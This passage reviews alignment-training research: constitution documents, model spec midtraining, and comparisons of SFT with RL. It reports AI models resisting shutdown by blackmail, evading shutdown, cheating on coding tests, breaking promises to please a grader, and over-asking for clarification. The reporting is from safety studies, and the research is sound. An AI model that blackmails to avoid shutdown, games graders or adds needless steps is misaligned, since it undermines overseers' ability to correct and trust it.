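Without the final rewrite, however, training on the advice data only lowered the rate from 22% to 19%, so having Claude advise someone else is of little use in itself. The first draft came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution, so that instruction wasn't enough either. The rewrite must have added something important, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was better reasons, closer agreement with the constitution or just better advice.

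Anthropic had switched off Claude's private reasoning for all of these datasets, so none contained reasoning traces. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the user reads. The improvement therefore can't have come from copying private deliberation, as it might in deliberative alignment. Yet the training changed how Claude deliberated in the blackmail test. In their example, the trained model considers five options, including blackmail, and decides to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders have approved it and because using the affair would be coercion.

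The advice data may be closer to the test than they look. When Anthropic generated the situations, it first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour it was worried about, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The trained model had already seen some of the test's moral subject matter, though not its format.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a similar method works on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the team listed desirable traits, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write and then refine advice that showed them, and trained Gemini 3 Flash on the result. The researchers tested the model as a therapist for a client with delusions, as an agent under pressure to meet a target, in the agentic misalignment evaluation, and against an auditor that adapted its pressure over five turns. Training on this advice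 improved the results on all four tests, though only mildly in some cases.

The team also found a risk in this kind of data. To teach the model not to act on unclear instructions, they wrote examples in which it asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even of questions such as "What is 1+1?". Mixing in ordinary chat data helped. Including reasons in the examples doesn't automatically prevent this problem, because if every example calls for some virtue, the model may learn to display it even where it isn't needed.

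### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues next tried to teach Claude the constitution directly, by training it on documents. They expected this to change what the model falls back on in situations its safety examples don't cover. They also hoped that a full description of Claude's character would let later fine-tuning on a few of its traits bring out the rest.

For variety, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several documents of each subtype. A fresh copy of Claude revised each document, and a final step scored it for consistency with the constitution. Some documents were neutral or critical, as real articles would be. The most useful documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might write about a country's constitution.

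When the researchers turned the same documents into conversations, with a user asking and Claude answering, the model remembered the constitution less accurately and invented more of it. They think this happened because a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, and learns from chat mainly how an assistant behaves. If the assistant in a conversation confidently states facts that the model has never seen, the model may learn that assistants make things up. On open-ended questions about values, documents worked only slightly better than conversations.

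Anthropic had already reduced misalignment with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. For a larger experiment, it wrote about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which the narration also describes how the AI makes decisions and copes with difficulty. For example, the AI might set a boundary in a tense conversation or deal with criticism of itself. Adding these stories to the constitutional documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

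Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That is well above the 1% from training on difficult advice, but the two figures come from different tests and starting models. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. Neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail, and the constitution doesn't mention the test scenarios.

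A model can learn what a constitution contains without adopting it. Anthropic found that models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had learnt more than the words. But the models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and even Claude Opus 4.5 still did. The gap was clearer at Google DeepMind, where the first models trained on documents could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team went many weeks without a positive result, often because the training damaged the model's other abilities, but its later document-trained models improved on most of the four tests.

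### Model spec midtraining

Kutasov and colleagues trained on their documents first and then on general chat data. In model spec midtraining, Li and colleagues trained first on documents about a model spec and then on demonstrations of the behaviour it describes. Many rules could fit those demonstrations, and the documents are meant to determine which one the model learns.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers wrote chat examples in which the assistant states preferences about cheese, such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or just because they like those cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents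 about a different spec, then trained both on identical cheese conversations.

The copy trained on the affordability documents gave answers that favoured cheaper and more accessible things in art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the two kinds of training reinforced each other.

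Bayes' theorem shows why they might. Suppose that there are four possible accounts of what the assistant prefers, and that the first three predict the cheese answers equally well and 100 times better than the fourth. With invented starting probabilities, and documents about affordability, an ideal learner would believe the following:

| What the assistant prefers | At the start | Cheese answers only | Documents only | Documents, then cheese answers |
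|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable things | 3% | 30% | 20% | 75% |
| American things | 3% | 30% | 3% | 11% |
| Certain cheeses and nothing else | 3% | 30% | 3% | 11% |
| Nothing in particular | 91% | 9% | 74% | 3% |

A learner that sees only the cheese answers can rule out indifference but can't tell which of the other three accounts is right. The documents alone favour affordability but leave the learner doubting that the assistant has any such preference. When the learner sees both, one account becomes much more likely than the rest.

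According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to explicitly present the behaviour as a result of the value. Including both in the same documents wasn't enough.

For the agentic misalignment evaluation, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and the protection of goals. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations without tools. The comparison was with the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, which trains on similar conversations with reasoning traces. These are the average misalignment rates:

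| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the SFT alone came close to the combined result. Documents followed by SFT on answers without traces also did better than SFT with traces on both models, so a model can learn to reason well in this test without copying reasoning traces. The advantage was much larger on Qwen2.5 than on Qwen3, perhaps because Qwen3 had already learnt to reason at length and so the traces helped it much more.

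The comparison slightly favours the documents, because they added 41 million tokens of training on a spec about the same temptation that the test used. Li and colleagues also varied the amount of SFT data. With the documents, Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer SFT answers to reach a given misalignment rate when the answers had no traces, and about ten times fewer when they did. But with the largest amounts of SFT data, SFT with traces matched the documents on Qwen3, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero.

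This may mean that traces and documents teach much the same thing, and that documents do so more efficiently. Or the test may have become too easy to distinguish two good methods, which is why Li and colleagues call for harder tests. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that documents teach something that a large enough set of reasoning traces can't.

### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI had tried a different kind of document two months before Anthropic published its results. It took the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, a study that trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each document describes an AI choosing between good and bad conduct, and explains why the AI avoided the alternative. In the original study, adding documents about AIs that chose well, as about 1% of the training text, cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions that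 had no matching documents. But the test was multiple choice, and a model that picks the right option may still act differently as an agent.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the good-conduct documents. A second copy received the same amount of text about AIs that behaved badly, and a third received neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

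On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences than in the earlier study. On seven tests in chat, the copy trained on good conduct and the copy trained on bad conduct mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy with no such documents. On agentic tests, which covered covert rule-breaking and coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies didn't differ significantly. The good-conduct copy did best at not falsifying logs and worst at verifying a long document.

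Surprisingly, documents about bad conduct helped in chat. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make the model more alert to the ways an AI can misbehave, and that this matters more than whether they set a good or bad example. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar result. Documents about bad conduct made the base model behave slightly worse, but after ordinary post-training it behaved better than one trained without the extra documents. OpenAI warns that such documents might only make a model better at noticing that it is being tested.

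Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with stories about badly behaved AIs, so some of the improvement it found might come from adding any text about AI ethics. This possibility weakens the evidence that models learn principles from documents. The objection applies less to the cheese experiment, because both models were trained on the same kind of documents and each learned the value that its own documents described.

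### A test on a larger model

The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* summarises a study led by Desiree Cho, a doctoral student there. Cho and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on an even mix of ordinary pretraining text and documents based on Anthropic's constitution. They compared it with a model trained only on the ordinary text, and tested both after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on school mathematics.

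At every stage, the model trained on the constitutional documents blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often and did better on safety questions that its documents didn't cover. Cho and colleagues also found that SFT made both models more likely to blackmail.

Immediately after midtraining, the model was also better at holding its position when a user pushed back and at resolving conflicts between values, but these gains disappeared after SFT. Cho and colleagues suggest that documents mainly change what a model does by default, and that resisting pressure is harder. The blackmail scenario doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also threatens the model and gives it a conflict to resolve.

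Versions of the documents that included a passage of explicit deliberation had no lasting advantage over versions without one. This is evidence against the idea that the reasons are responsible for the documents' effect, although the researchers suspect that they hadn't specified the deliberation precisely enough.

### Why the results differ

The studies trained different models on different documents, and they also differed in what came next and what they tested:

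| Model | Subject of the documents | Next stage | Result for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude base model | Constitution, stories about good AIs | General chat data | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | Spec on self-preservation | SFT on answers that follow the spec | Misalignment fell to 5% and 7% |
| Model the size of o4-mini | AIs choosing between good and bad conduct | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, no safety training | No average gain on covert actions and cheating |
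| 120-billion-parameter model | Constitution | SFT, then mathematics | Blackmail fell by about 18 points |

The results are more consistent than they seem. OpenAI ran a version of the blackmail scenario but counted it among the chat tests, so its agentic average doesn't include blackmail. On that test, the model trained on good-conduct documents did substantially better than the one trained on no documents, and better than the one trained on bad-conduct documents. So all four studies found less blackmail after training on documents. The disappointing results came from tests of covert actions and cheating on code, which neither Anthropic's document experiments nor those of Li and colleagues included. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

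OpenAI also left out the demonstrations. Li and colleagues found that documents alone achieved much less than documents followed by examples of the intended behaviour, and the Bayesian table gives a reason to expect this. OpenAI omitted safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, but this meant it tested only the weaker half of the method.

The amount of text is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI used 340 million tokens, more than eight times as many as Li and colleagues. It may matter more that OpenAI trained on the documents with nothing else mixed in. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) found that keeping some pretraining text in the mix worked much better than switching entirely to specialised data. This is only weak evidence, because the study wasn't about safety and its models had at most a billion parameters.

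The order of training probably isn't the explanation either. The largest improvements came in the agentic experiments, where Li and colleagues trained finished chat models on the documents to see whether the method would help models already in use. If order were the explanation, the documents might be expected to work best before a model has any idea of itself as an assistant, because it can then take them as a description of what it will become.

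Another difference is whether the documents create a new association or try to break an old one. Pretraining doesn't firmly link cream cheese to affordability or to America, so the documents didn't have to override a strong association. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests often become worse behaved in general, apparently because they associate cheating with being bad. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an attempt at the harder task of breaking this association. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented such cheating as acceptable and useful to developers, then used RL to teach the model to cheat.

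The model defended the new view when questioned and in debates. But it became more misaligned than a model without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a misbehaviour scale across repeated runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. When the documents instead linked cheating to particular ethical opinions that had no earlier connection to it, the models that learned to cheat did adopt those opinions. Anthropic's results show that documents can weaken at least one old association, the one between AIs and resisting shutdown. Still, a model's agreement with a principle is poor evidence of how that principle will affect what the model learns later.

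### Rules that no example demonstrates

The main reason to teach principles is that they may cover cases for which the developer has no examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with an invented job, in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trade route. It can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter with seven rules. The charter is fictional, so the model can't know it from pretraining.

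They first repeated the cheese result in this setting. They trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

An ideal learner would also change its mind. In the earlier example, a single answer on which two rules disagreed changed the odds 99-fold, and here there were 164 such answers, all favouring the same rule. Documents can settle a question that the examples leave open, but they can't easily outweigh examples that contradict them. The result matters in practice because real training sets contain mistakes, and a developer may not know which principles those mistakes contradict. Asking the model wouldn't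 reveal the problem, since it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

In another experiment, every example followed the charter, but the examples demonstrated only five of its seven rules. The model could learn the other two only from the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

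Even these gains came partly from examples. Many of the documents contained worked cases of a dispatcher applying the rules. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions, the gains shrank in both models. In a second setting, an invented programming language, models became less likely to follow undemonstrated rules as they trained on examples of the other rules.

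Most of these conditions had only one training run, and choosing ships is much simpler than deciding whether to blackmail someone. The charter's rules are also largely arbitrary, so a model can't infer one from another, whereas it might infer from a general respect for people that it shouldn't threaten Kyle. But Anthropic's stories show AIs acting well as well as explaining why, and its difficult-advice data consists of demonstrations. Anthropic's results therefore don't establish that a model can learn good conduct from principles alone.

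## Whether reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation

Reasoning traces and stated reasons change what a model copies, but most of these methods still train it to copy. Some researchers think copying is itself the problem, because a model that imitates answers memorises them, while a model that tries its own answers and receives a score learns something it can use elsewhere. Others think the training objective matters much less than the examples, the amount of training and the strength of the model. The results for reinforcement learning look impressive, but in most of the comparisons it differed from supervised fine-tuning in several ways besides the training objective.

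### Card games and street directions

The best-known evidence for RL comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which reads text and images, on two tasks. In the first, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. The prompt stated the values of the jacks, queens and kings, which were all 10 in training but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model had to find its way through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use directions such as "slightly right". Other tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities.

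The SFT and RL runs started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), which had already had some SFT, and used equal amounts of computation. These are the scores in the unfamiliar versions, in per cent:

| Unfamiliar version | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
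| Streets as text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets as images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets as images, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. This seems to conflict with the underdetermination argument, which applies equally to both methods. The rule never changed during training, so a model that always counts a king as 10 would earn the same reward as one that reads the value from the prompt.

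The starting scores suggest that SFT's worst results here are largely due to forgetting, not an inability to learn a general rule. Before the extra training, the model already took 80.8% of steps correctly with the unfamiliar directions, so it could read the new rule and apply it. RL kept that ability, while SFT on compass directions destroyed it. A model that answers "northeast" when only "left" and "right" count is wrong every time, even if its route is correct.

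RL also depended on a checking program, which scored each attempt and gave the model feedback on its mistakes before it tried again. With the same computation, RL raised the card-game score under the new values by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts per problem, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. RL needed some SFT first. Without it, the Llama model gave such rambling answers that the program couldn't extract anything to score, and every RL run failed. But after too much SFT, the model overfitted to the old rule, and RL couldn't restore its performance under the new one.

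### Why a model's own answers change it less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain why RL might preserve old abilities. Many different models can do equally well on a new task, and RL tends to find one close to the model it started from. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer $y$:

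$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as $q$ favours answers that $p$ considers unlikely. In this invented example, $p$ is a model before safety training, and two trained models both refuse every harmful request:

| Reply to a harmful request | Before training | Trained on its own refusals | Trained on another model's refusals |
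|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| "I can't help with that" | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| "Sorry, no" | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| A formal refusal citing the law | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.92 | 3.91 |

Both trained models score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but the one trained to copy another model has moved much further from the original model. The model in the third column sampled its own replies and kept only the refusals, so the proportions of different refusals relative to each other stayed the same. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this kind of filtering gives the closest distribution to the original in which every answer succeeds. They also prove that, under some simplifying conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful model closest to the original.

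Their experiments fit this account. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT reached similar scores but weakened older skills. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition task and 71% in the language models. The theorem uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the measurements, but in the image task both directions predicted forgetting well.

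RL differs from SFT in two ways that might explain this. The model learns from its own answers, and it learns to avoid the wrong ones. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, taking fresh samples as it changed. It forgot roughly as little as a model trained with full RL. A model trained with a method that used wrong answers from another model forgot roughly as much as one trained with SFT. RL therefore caused less forgetting because the model learned from its own answers.

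SFT can get the same benefit with well-chosen data. In the image task, SFT on the correct labels closest to how the starting model already tended to answer caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. This weakens the claim that the objective sets the limit, because the same SFT loss gave good or bad results depending on which answers it was trained on.

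The study measured forgetting, not safe behaviour in new situations. Staying close to the starting model helps when that model already handles the new situation well, as in the street navigation task. It's less obviously useful for the agentic misalignment evaluation, where the Qwen model that SIGMA started from misbehaved in 79% of runs.

### Reinforcement learning as safety training

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared SFT and RL on harmful requests. They ran SFT on the STAR-1 dataset and RL on its prompts alone, with a reward model scoring the responses. They also tried SFT on two other safety datasets with reasoning traces. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. AttaQ is a set of adversarial questions, and AIR-Bench covers 314 risks drawn from regulations and company policies.

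| Training | DeepSeek 7B, AttaQ | DeepSeek 7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on the STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL did best in every column, but it beat SFT with STAR-1 data by only 0.02 to 0.07. As training data for SFT, STAR-1 beat SafeChain by 0.22 to 0.39. The choice of data therefore mattered much more than the choice between SFT and RL, at least when the options included a dataset as poor as SafeChain.

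Jia and colleagues also found that SFT on STAR-1 barely helped IBM's Granite model, raising its AttaQ score by 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model. They think this is because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 traces, which therefore suit models from the same family. RL avoids this problem because each model learns from its own answers. But the reward model also supplied information about good answers that the STAR-1 examples lacked. The AttaQ score comes from a different reward model, which may share some preferences with the one used in training. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests in chat, so results on them are weak evidence about unfamiliar settings such as office work with tools.

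OpenAI has tested more distant kinds of transfer. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write realistic conversations in 12 domains. Each conversation tests one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction. In one, a user has 50 minutes before a VIP tour to make the lights on 620 warehouse robots look brighter, which would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. Responses score higher for proposing the least risky plan that works, with a small trial and a way to reverse the change.

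The researchers replaced 5% of a standard RL mix with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained with the same amount of computation on the standard mix alone. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on three.

They then restricted the 5% to health conversations. The model still did better on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health, including tests of deception and blackmail. On a test made up of impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When they instead left out health and science, the model still improved on health questions.

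The gains depended on the choice of reward. Rewarding the traits improved scores on seven of the ten tests Jagadeesh and colleagues examined, but none improved significantly when they used the same conversations and rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, but they can't account for all of the gains, because the trait-trained model also did better on 19 of 20 tests in cases where neither model refused.

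This is strong evidence that RL on good conduct in one domain can improve conduct in others. It doesn't show that RL does this better than SFT, because the comparison model was also trained with RL. Anthropic got similar transfer from SFT, where training on three million tokens of advice in chat nearly eliminated misbehaviour by an agent with tools. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of SFT may bring out a character only shallowly while RL fixes it more firmly, but they didn't test this by running the trait training with SFT.

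### Longer training and better examples

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute some of SFT's reputation for memorising to stopping training too early. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces, all ending in the correct answer. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but little better at science and coding, and worse at following instructions. Earlier studies had reported this pattern as a failure to generalise.

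Ren and colleagues then continued training for eight passes. On several tests outside mathematics, performance first fell, then recovered and finally rose above the base model's level, apparently because the model learnt to write at length before it learnt to reason well. Early in training, it wrote very long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, its responses became shorter and more accurate, and in the correct ones it checked its own work more.

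Repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. In two runs with the same number of training steps and examples per step, the model saw either 2,500 problems eight times or 20,000 problems once. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 59.9% after the repeated problems and 46.8% after the single pass. Clear signs of overfitting appeared mainly when the researchers combined 16 passes with a constant, high learning rate.

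The quality and form of the examples mattered as well. These are Qwen3-14B's scores outside mathematics after training on different data, in per cent:

| Training data | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Verified mathematics with long traces | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same answers without the traces | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath, with lower-quality solutions | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
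| A number game with long traces | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The number game, Countdown, is a toy arithmetic task much like the card game that Chu and colleagues used. SFT on the card game made their model worse even at the same game with new card values, whereas SFT on Countdown improved performance in coding and science. Ren and colleagues point out that the earlier study used no long reasoning traces. They think the model transfers ways of working, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake.

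A stronger model benefits more from the same examples. Training on Countdown traces raised the 14-billion-parameter model's science score by 8.9 points, but the 8-billion-parameter model's by only 1.9. The weakest models mostly copied the length of the traces. *LIMA* and other early SFT studies used models that would now count as weak reasoners, so their results may understate what SFT can do today.

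Ren and colleagues had no RL runs, so their results show that SFT can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as RL. RL may also have contributed indirectly. The results were similar when the traces came from DeepSeek-R1, which had learnt to reason through RL. Perhaps RL is better at discovering a good way of reasoning and SFT can then pass it on. These results concern ability, however, and the same training made the models less safe, so a way of reasoning can transfer without good conduct.

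*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images, also focuses on the training data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap with RL.

### Safety results that point to the data

Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT behaved similarly to the production versions, which surprised Google DeepMind because it had expected RL to matter more. The similarity held for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the comparison covered ethical dilemmas, harmful and harmless requests, cheating on a coding task, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

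This shows that SFT can produce most of the safety behaviour of a current commercial model, but it doesn't rule out that RL could do better. One reader objected that Google may be bad at safety RL. The tests may also miss whatever RL changed. Google DeepMind doesn't extend the claim to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

SIGMA offers a more direct comparison because its SFT and RL runs used the same starting model and the same prompts. On the agentic misalignment evaluation, the average misalignment rate was 3.8% after SFT and 9.0% after RL. Zhang and colleagues also tested for power-seeking, such as evading shutdown, which fell from 56.6% to 19.7% with SFT and to 28.9% with RL. The harm scores on AgentHarm were almost identical, at 14.8 and 14.9. The gap was larger for the versions of deliberative alignment that they built for comparison, which had a misalignment rate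 of 11.6% after SFT and 25.1% after RL.

However, SFT had an important advantage in these runs. The SFT model learnt directly from reasoning traces that discussed the spec, while the RL model had to infer the rules from only the scores for its final answers.

The results of RL also depended heavily on the reward. When the reward measured only agreement with the spec, the AgentHarm score got worse, rising from 22.6 to 26.7. When it used only the checklist for each task, the AgentHarm score improved but the agentic misalignment score barely did. The model needed both rewards to improve on both tests. Like SFT on bad examples, RL with a badly chosen reward can fail.

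In its experiments with tool definitions, Anthropic still used RL but changed the training data. Most of its harmlessness environments had a harmful request or a jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues left the user's message unchanged but added descriptions of tools and made the system prompts more varied and complex. Some of these prompts described a situation where helping would supposedly be acceptable. The model never needed the tools, and there was always a user in the conversation, so the training was still quite unlike the blackmail scenario.

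Adding these environments made misalignment fall faster during training. The researchers call the gain substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they report the result, and the second description seems safer. They changed the system prompts and the tools together, so the gain may not come from the tool definitions. Even so, RL generalised better with more varied data and the same objective. Kutasov and colleagues also report that their prompt datasets had similar effects when used for RL as for SFT, provided that the rewards favoured good conduct, but they give no figures.

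### Learning to please the grader

RL has a weakness that SFT on written answers largely avoids. A model trained with a grader may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, this model behaves exactly like one that has learnt the intended conduct.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its developer or tries to please the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can finish only by breaking the promise. A model that follows its developer should keep the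 promise more often when it believes the leadership prefers honesty, while a model that tries to please the grader should keep it more often when it believes the grader does.

They applied this test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
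|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader. When the grader rewarded finishing, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations, which used preferences about things like quotation marks as a substitute for honesty. Over the RL run, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, but its choices between other parties changed little.

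A rule can spread in RL without ever being the thing that the grader rewards. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a coding problem. Four begin by guessing what the grader will check, and three of these pass. Of the other six, three pass. If training keeps only the passing solutions, then half of them involve guessing about the grader, up from 40%. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, gives this change in general:

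$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a solution with the trait and 0 for one without it, and $\bar z$ is the average. Training multiplies a solution's probability by $w$, which is 10/6 for a passing solution here and 0 for a failing one. The covariance is 0.1, which is the same 10-point increase. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation in simulations and on small language models. In the simulations, a trait that wasn't part of the reward became more common if it was correlated with high reward and less common if it was correlated with low reward. A trait that doesn't appear in any response can't spread.

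Filtering a model's own answers for SFT has the same effect, since it also keeps the answers that passed. SFT on answers written by people doesn't select for guessing about a grader, but a model could still pick up the habit if it is trained on another model's traces.

More varied training might make this problem worse. With 100 training environments of equal size, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in only 1% of training, while trying to please the grader can earn reward in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal account of such pressures and predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which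 reward-seeking wins out if training is varied enough, even when it is very rare at the start.

This complicates Anthropic's encouraging result about variety. Varied environments can rule out a crude rule such as "refuse if a dangerous item is named", because a model that follows it will eventually lose some reward. But they can't rule out "do what the grader rewards", because that rule differs from good behaviour only when the grader makes mistakes, and following it still earns reward then. A fall in blackmail after varied RL could therefore come from better values or from a better guess about what the test rewards.

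It isn't clear how general the problem is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran the same kind of test on Olmo 3 before and after RL and didn't find the effect. So probably not every RL run produces a model that tries to please the grader, but o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to say why Olmo didn't become one. OpenAI's run also left out safety training, so its result doesn't show how a finished model would behave. Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training is enough to remove the tendency, since it has nothing to penalise when a model correctly guesses what the grader wants.

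### An experiment that could decide between them

No published comparison holds the data, the computation and the reasoning equal:

| Comparison | Held equal | Differed | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, changed rules | Starting model, computation | RL relied on repeated attempts with feedback | RL |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, forgetting | Starting model, prompts | Whose answers the model learnt from | RL, matched by training on its own correct answers |
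| Jia and colleagues, harmful requests | Starting model, prompts | SFT copied DeepSeek-R1, RL used a reward model | RL, narrowly |
| Zhang and colleagues, agents | Starting model, prompts | SFT copied reasoning about the spec, RL saw only scores | SFT |

A fair test would compare four training methods using the same starting model, prompts and judge: SFT on another model's approved answers, SFT on the model's own approved answers sampled once at the start, SFT on its own approved answers sampled afresh throughout training, and full RL. Researchers would run each method with and without reasoning traces, and on both a narrow and a varied set of prompts. Either all the models or none should train on text written with the spec in view. The compute total for each method should include writing and judging answers, which accounts for a large part of RL's compute.

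That makes 16 conditions, and each needs several runs. SIGMA's misalignment rates varied between 1.1% and 9.8% as the amount of data changed, with no clear trend, so a single run can easily be off by four points. If that scatter is typical, five runs per condition would give a standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference between two conditions. A gap like that between SIGMA's 3.8% and 9.0% would then be just large enough to take seriously.

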